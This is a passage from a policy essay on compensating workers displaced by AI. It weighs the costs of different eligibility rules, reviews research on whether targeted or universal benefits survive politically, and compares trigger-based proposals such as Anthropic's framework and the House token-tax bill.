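The cost per worker reached stays the same if both groups claim at equal rates, because the programme pays fewer people of each kind. But petitions now miss four in five of the people they are meant for, and the occupation list reaches nearly three times as many people as petitions do. The 90 per cent figure for employers' statements is generous, because reaching it would require employers to give officials the workers' names, which California's notices do not include.

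Gaming would change the employers' row most. If half of all employers began to name AI in every layoff to help their staff, and the rest didn't change, the programme would pay 110 AI-displaced workers and 404 others before allowing for take-up. The cost per worker reached would rise from $14,000 to about $46,700, nearly as much as if the programme ignored the cause of layoffs. Countermeasures can also exclude displaced workers without lowering the cost per worker reached. Suppose a one-year rule on recorded occupations removed 20 retitled packers from the occupation list, along with 12 agents whom AI had displaced but who had started recently. The programme would save $320,000, but the cost per worker reached would stay at $26,667.

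All these costs count the payments to other workers as waste. If a legislator counts only half of that money as waste, the cost per AI-displaced worker is $12,500 for petitions, $19,333 for the index and $30,000 for the cause-blind benefit. If none of it is waste, every rule costs $10,000 per AI-displaced worker, and the cause-blind benefit is the best of the five because it misses nobody. It still needs the larger budget, though. With only the $1.2 million that petitions would cost, it would pay $1,200 a person.

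Many legislators will be somewhere in between. Suppose one thinks that $1 paid to an AI-displaced worker does $3 worth of good. Before accounting for take-up, she should prefer the index to petitions if $1 paid to any other displaced worker does at least 42 cents' worth of good. She should prefer the cause-blind benefit to the index only if that $1 does at least 81 cents' worth.

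## Whether targeted or universal payments last

The comparison of the five rules assumed that Congress would keep funding whichever one it chose, but legislators can cut a programme or let it expire. A cheap rule is of little use if its programme ends before the layoffs come. Many scholars think programmes for a small group are especially vulnerable because few voters have a reason to defend them. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns benefits for the poor rather than for workers displaced by a particular cause.

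### Why voters might abandon a narrow programme

In 1998, the Swedish sociologists Palme and Korpi argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* that countries which target benefits narrowly at the poor do less to reduce poverty and inequality. They reasoned that when only the poor receive a benefit, middle-income voters pay for it and get nothing, so they side with richer voters to keep it small. Middle-income voters who also receive the benefit side with poorer voters and accept higher taxes.

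Suppose one country spends 1 per cent of national income on a targeted benefit, and 80 per cent of the money reaches the poorest fifth of its people. They receive 0.8 per cent of national income. Another country spends 5 per cent on equal payments to everyone. The poorest fifth get only a fifth of that money, but that is 1 per cent of national income.

Korpi and Palme found that, among 11 rich countries in the mid-1980s, those that targeted benefits at the poor tended to reduce poverty and inequality less than those with universal benefits. They did not test their political explanation, that the design of benefits changes which voters side with each other. A programme for workers displaced by AI differs from a poverty programme, since a well-paid analyst could qualify. But it has the same political weakness as benefits for the poor if most voters pay for it and never expect to claim.

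The political economists Moene and Wallerstein, in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, built a model of how such a voter decides. Their population consists of people permanently outside the labour market, wage earners who may lose a job and later find another, and high earners who never lose theirs. Most adults have work and the high earners are a minority, so the employed wage earner casts the deciding vote. Her income depends on the tax rate *t*, the revenue per adult *T*, the employed share of adults *e*, and the share of the revenue *g* that goes to people in work:

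income in work = (1 − *t*) × wage + *gT* ÷ *e*

income out of work = (1 − *g*)*T* ÷ (1 − *e*)

Take a country where 80 per cent of adults work, the average wage is $60,000 and the deciding voter earns $45,000. Ignoring the cost of collecting it, a 5 per cent tax raises $2,400 per adult. The voter pays $2,250, and what she gets back depends on the targeting:

| Who receives the money | She gets while working | She gets while out of work |
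|---|---|---|
| Only people without work | $0 | $12,000 |
| Everyone equally | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Only people in work | $3,000 | $0 |

The first row is insurance, and the last is pure redistribution from people who earn more than she does. If AI raises high earners' pay and cuts hers to $40,000, leaving the average unchanged, the tax costs her only $2,000 for the same $12,000 of cover. But she also has less money to spend on insurance. At the levels of risk aversion economists usually estimate, her lower income affects her vote more than the lower cost of cover does, so she votes for a lower tax. If the money went only to people with jobs, she would vote for a higher one.

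Moene and Wallerstein found that, among 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995, those with more unequal pay spent less on insurance against lost income. The countries also differed in many other ways, so this is modest evidence for the model. If the model is right, AI could weaken political support for helping laid-off workers by widening the pay gap just as more of them need help.

In a companion paper, Moene and Wallerstein (2001), in *Targeting and political support for welfare spending*, showed that a majority may prefer no benefit at all if it is narrow enough, even when it costs almost nothing. The reason is that most voters' chance of receiving it also falls to almost nothing. Suppose AI displaces one worker in 100 each year, other causes displace two in 100, and displaced workers receive $10,000. A lorry driver on average pay has the normal risk from other causes but only a one in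 1,000 risk from AI. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when she is out of work, her choices look like this:

| Programme | Her yearly tax | Payment she can expect on average | What that is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displacement only | $100 | $10 | $30 |
| Any displacement | $300 | $210 | $630 |

A voter whose job is at lower risk from AI votes against a targeted programme that costs her $100 but for a universal one that costs her $300. A customer-service agent with a 4 per cent risk of displacement by AI would gladly pay for either, but few voters do that job.

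The driver would vote differently if she believed, rightly or wrongly, that AI threatened her own work. She might also vote differently if AI companies paid the $100. Voters are not wholly selfish, either. Moene and Wallerstein account for this by treating a voter's concern for unemployed people like concern for her own future, which raises the benefit she will support.

### How the paradox has held up

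The pattern that Palme and Korpi found has mostly faded. In *For the Poor, but Not Only the Poor*, Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2016) found a very weak relationship between how much a country's benefits favour the poor and how much they reduce inequality, and effectively none under some reasonable measures. They also report that the political scientist Lane Kenworthy repeated the original calculation with later data and found no association by the 2000s, largely because Denmark had begun to target more and the United States less. Changes in two countries could alter the result because the calculation covered only ten or eleven.

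Research still supports part of the original argument. The political scientists Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël used a different measure of universalism in 20 countries and found that more universal systems spent more, and that higher spending was associated with less poverty. David Brady and Amie Bostic found that targeting was associated with weaker public support for redistribution but not with more poverty. Neither kind of benefit is safe from cuts. Kenneth Nelson followed 18 countries from 1990 to 2002 and found that social insurance held up slightly better than means-tested aid, but in nearly half the countries means-tested aid held up better than at least one insurance scheme.

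Marx and colleagues found the strongest redistribution in countries that combine broad programmes with one or two tightly targeted ones. Voters may accept extra help for a few people when they are covered for the main risks themselves. That would favour Leibenluft's plan, which raises basic support for all displaced workers and adds targeted help, over a stand-alone AI programme, which would lack that broad support.

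### Which American programmes grew

In the United States, federal spending on programmes limited by income has grown faster than spending on the main universal ones, which counts against the view that only universal programmes last. Greenstein (2022), in *Targeting, Universalism, and Other Factors Affecting Social Programs’ Political Strength*, compared spending in 1979 and 2019, both peak years for the economy. After allowing for inflation and population growth, spending on programmes limited by income rose by 280 per cent (3.39 per cent a year). Spending on the three big universal programmes, Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance, rose by 154 per cent (2.36 per cent a year).

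Programmes differed more within the targeted and universal groups than between them. Medicaid, which provides health care to people on low incomes, grew faster than Medicare, which covers older people whatever their income. Cash welfare for poor families fell by 78 per cent between 1993 and 2016. Unemployment insurance, which is universal in the sense that it has no income limit, covered 41 per cent of unemployed people in 1979 and 28 per cent in 2019.

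Greenstein concludes that several other features matter more than whether a programme has an income limit. Programmes did better if they required a work record, reached part of the middle class, provided food or health care instead of cash, or operated through the tax system. They also did better if the federal government paid the whole cost and set the rules, and if funding was automatic instead of needing a yearly vote. The weakest programmes served jobless adults who were not elderly, disabled or raising children.

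A cash payment to workers displaced by AI would have the two worst features on this list, because it would be paid in money and would go to adults whom voters expect to work. Its one good feature would be that claimants must have held a job. Senator Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund would also depend on annual votes, which is another weakness. Outside veterans' health care, non-defence spending that depends on annual votes grew by only 1.8 per cent in 40 years, after adjusting for inflation and population growth.

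Greenstein founded the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that has long defended aid to low-income families. His data end before the most recent cuts. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years and food aid by nearly $190 billion. The law made no comparable direct cuts to Social Security or Medicare. The growth he documented is still accurate, but programmes for low-income people now look less secure than they did in 2022.

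### Trade Adjustment Assistance and its bargains

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) expanded several times in its 60 years, although it served few people. Its expansions usually came when a president needed votes for something else:

| Year | Change to the programme | What Congress was also deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Creation | President Kennedy's power to cut tariffs |
| 1974 | Looser causal test | New power to negotiate trade deals |
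| 1981 | Smaller allowances | President Reagan's budget cuts |
| 1993 | Cover for plants that moved to Mexico or Canada | The North American Free Trade Agreement |
| 2002 | Cover for suppliers' workers | Renewed power to negotiate trade deals |
| 2009 | Cover for service workers | The economic stimulus law |
| 2011 | Return of much of the 2009 expansion | Trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama |
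| 2015 | Renewal until 2021 | Renewed power to negotiate trade deals |

In 2021 Congress had no major trade deal to pass. Many Republicans would renew Trade Adjustment Assistance only together with the president's trade negotiating authority, which had also expired, while many Democrats wanted to renew the aid on its own. The House included a renewal in a China competition bill in early 2022, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

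Trade Adjustment Assistance closed in two steps, both of which Congress had written into the 2015 law. According to the fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024), narrower rules from July 2021 excluded more than 40,000 workers, including those in services. From 1 July 2022, the Labor Department could no longer investigate petitions. Workers in groups already certified also received no benefits if they still had their jobs on that date, including about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee.

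Workers and states kept filing petitions anyway. By 9 December 2024 the department had 995 it could not investigate, covering an estimated 150,058 workers. Only 28 dated from before the closure. The need remained, but the people affected were scattered across the country and had little power to make Congress act.

An AI programme could depend on a similar bargain. AI companies also want things from Congress, such as a single set of federal rules in place of differing state laws, and legislators could demand compensation for workers in return. Judging by the trade record, legislators would probably do better to make the programme permanent as part of that bargain, because the companies will have less reason to support a renewal once they have what they wanted.

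### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest-running universal cash payment in the United States. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the new Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children.

Even a payment to everyone needed an eligibility rule, and the US Supreme Court struck down Alaska's first one. The legislature had planned to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a resident since then would have received $1,050 and a newcomer $50. The Court ruled in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) that this discriminated unlawfully against newer residents, and the state paid everybody $1,000 instead.

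Voters have defended the dividend. In 1999 about 83 per cent rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. But when oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which the legislature must approve each year.

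Alaska's legislators have continued to argue about the size of the Permanent Fund dividend. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including a supplement for energy costs, and fell to $1,000 in 2025. Universal eligibility has kept the dividend in place but has not protected its value, since the 2025 payment was the same sum as in 1982 and was worth less than a third as much.

Such a payment also needs a lot of capital. The fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each. A national fund with as much per person would need about $37 trillion. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would give each American about $147 a year.

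### The child tax credit that expired

Broad coverage did not keep the expanded child tax credit of 2021 from ending after one year. Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and for the first time paid it in full to parents with no earnings. From July to December, the government sent part of it as monthly payments, which by December reached the families of about 61 million children. The child poverty rate, by the Census Bureau measure that counts such benefits, fell to 5.2 per cent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, after the expansion and other pandemic aid had ended.

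Congress approved the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit for only one year, at a cost of about $105 billion. Supporters hoped pressure from parents would make it impossible to withdraw. But the Senate was evenly divided, so one Democrat, Joe Manchin, could block the renewal. He objected to its cost and to paying parents who did not work. Families had received only six monthly payments, which gave them little time to organise.

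The older child tax credit, which requires earnings, continued after the expanded version expired, and Congress raised it to $2,200 per child in 2025. Both versions served most families with children, so breadth cannot explain why only one survived. The work requirement, the cost and the expiry date are better explanations.

### Expiry dates, funding and organised support

These cases differ most in what happened when legislators failed to agree. TAA and the larger child credit ended automatically. Social Security continues under permanent law, so opponents need a majority to cut it. Alaska's dividend falls in between. Legislators have to vote for it every year, but if they didn't, they would have to explain to every household why no payment had arrived.

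A dedicated tax helps a programme last, though it does not guarantee enough money. Coal miners with black lung disease have received federal benefits since 1970, and since 1978 a tax on coal has paid much of the cost. The programme has lasted more than half a century, even though it is narrower than TAA and has a strict test of cause. Its trust fund has borrowed billions of dollars from the Treasury, partly because the tax has not kept up with the cost. Congress twice let the tax rate fall after 2018, before making the higher rate permanent in 2022. Benefits continued throughout because the right to them did not expire with the tax.

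Miners also had a union and an illness that doctors could diagnose. Other programmes have depended on supporters who were not beneficiaries. Greenstein notes that hospitals and state governments defend Medicaid, and that farm-state legislators accept food aid because they need city legislators' votes for farm bills. Training colleges might defend a compensation programme that pays for courses. Direct payments to 60 former customer-service agents would have no such supporters, and the agents would have little reason to stay in touch once they found other work.

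Voters' views on who deserves help are harder to address through programme design. Those views could help an AI programme, since the displaced workers did nothing wrong. But the same is true of most people on unemployment insurance, and several states still shortened their benefits in the 2010s. A long work record seems to win more support from voters than a blameless layoff. A drafter could therefore base the length of benefits on years of contributions, though young workers would then get less.

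### What compensation does to elections

Legislators who are indifferent to laid-off workers may still care about their votes. Margalit found that trade-related job losses hurt the incumbent party more in 2004 when claims for aid were refused, and two later studies also suggest that compensation changes politics. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc, 2021) found that places where more workers had received trade aid later produced fewer requests for protective tariffs. *Trump and Trade* (Ritchie and You, 2021) found that trade aid reduced support in the 2016 election for Donald Trump, who had campaigned against trade deals.

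The three studies found effects in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely. But they compare places, so they cannot show whether the laid-off workers or their neighbours voted differently. Places with high approval rates may also have had better state agencies or stronger unions. Finally, the studies compare more trade aid with less, so they cannot show whether a benefit of the same size, paid regardless of why workers lost their jobs, would have calmed voters as well.

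If compensation does reduce anger about AI, AI companies have a reason to support it. But that effect did not save trade aid. A member of Congress may gain little credit for a federal letter that arrives months after a layoff, and by the next renewal vote, different workers are losing their jobs.

### What voters say about AI and aid

Telling people that technology has taken jobs does not reliably make them more willing to compensate workers. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik gave Americans a news story about a factory closing and varied the reason. Support for government action rose sharply, but mostly for trade protection. Support for payments to the workers increased only when the story blamed bad management, not when it blamed technology. People may be more willing to compensate workers when they can blame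 somebody, and managers who buy software seem less blameworthy than managers who ruin a company.

Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) reports three experiments in which she told American workers about automation's past and possible future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare policy. The experiments predate the wave of AI layoffs in 2026. Someone whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may react more strongly than someone reading a paragraph in a survey.

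Support for universal payments depends on the circumstances the survey question describes. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 per cent of Americans favoured a guaranteed income if machines could do most human jobs. In 2020 Pew asked about $1,000 a month for all adults, without that condition, and 45 per cent favoured it while 54 per cent opposed it. Other differences in wording and the three years between the surveys could account for some of the gap, but the gap suggests that people are more willing to accept universal payments as a response to mass joblessness than as a permanent policy.

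A payment's name also affects public support for it. Greenstein cites research in which support for the child tax credit fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a survey question called it cash for families. A drafter could reasonably deliver AI payments as a tax credit, but workers with urgent bills would need it monthly. The 2021 child tax credit shows that monthly payments do not guarantee political support.

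### Payments that wait for a trigger

Several current proposals try to combine the low cost of a narrow programme with the wide appeal of a universal one. They would start or expand as economic conditions worsened. For comparison, the table also lists a benefit for individual displaced workers and a universal fund with no trigger:

| Proposal | Who would benefit | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden's Transition Wages | Workers displaced by AI who retrain | Each worker's displacement |
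| House token-tax bill | People hired in the sectors it funds | Tax rates rise with unemployment |
| Alex Bores's AI dividend | All Americans | Signs of economic damage from AI |
| Anthropic's framework | Wider groups at each stage | Unemployment of about 5%, 10% or a record level |
| Sanders's AI wealth fund | All Americans | None |

Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for the House in New York, launched his "AI dividend" plan in April 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The plan is separate from the small private scheme of the same name. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* compares Bores's plan to fire insurance and names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, shrinking wages in affected sectors, and a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth.

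The first trigger would count people who stop looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. An ageing population also lowers the share, because more people are retired, but counting only people aged 25 to 54 would largely solve that. The other two triggers are harder to apply because an official would have to decide which sectors AI had affected, or how much of a rise in productivity was due to AI. This applies the cause test to the whole economy instead of to a worker. The official would have to decide only once, but billions of dollars would depend on the decision, so the pressure would be intense.

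The House bill from Casar and two colleagues ties its tax on AI companies to the unemployment rate. Osmonbekov reports that when unemployment is 5 per cent or less, the companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. If the companies together had $100 billion of taxable revenue, the 3 per cent tax would raise $3 billion a year. That would cover $10,000 for each worker whose job Challenger counts as lost to AI, but only about an eighth of the $25 billion needed to pay every displaced worker the same amount. Split among all Americans, it would be about $9 each. The bill would spend the money on creating jobs, which fits the public's preference for help connected with work.

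Anthropic's (2026) economic policy framework, published in June, has three stages. At about 5 per cent unemployment, it would offer wage insurance and give people investment accounts, starting with groups such as children, new workers and people in the most exposed occupations. At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and pay for the basic needs of people who have exhausted it or can document an unsuccessful search for a first job. If unemployment passed historical peaks, it would move towards paying everyone the same benefit and consider a universal basic income, which Anthropic does not yet endorse. Anthropic offers to pay its "fair share" of new taxes but does not specify the rates.

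Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so about ten million more people would have to be unemployed to reach the second stage, far more than a shock to a few occupations would produce. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment and participation too, but uses unemployment as the main trigger. The third stage also needs a numerical threshold, because US unemployment peaked at 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and at about 25 per cent in 1933.

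Since 1970 the US Extended Benefits programme has used a trigger to lengthen unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Greenstein adds that in the early 1980s Congress made it harder for states to qualify. The programme survived, but this change cut it without reducing the weekly benefit. Writing the trigger into law does not prevent such cuts, though it does require a recorded vote to make them.

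Gene Sperling, a former senior economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, raises a different objection to universal plans without a trigger. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that paying dividends means accepting joblessness when the government should be aiming for full employment. This objection applies most strongly to payments meant to replace wages. It applies less to Senator Bernie Sanders's fund, which would take a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in shares, because the fund would probably pay each person too little to live on and people would still need jobs.

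The most immediate obstacle to any of these plans is winning support from both parties. All the sponsors Blake lists for Wyden's bill are Democrats, as are the token tax's three sponsors. Republicans have joined Democrats on smaller measures. One bill would improve the tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. Another would give companies a tax credit for 30 per cent of what they spend on teaching workers AI skills, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The credit would go to employers who keep their staff, so none of the 60 laid-off agents would benefit.
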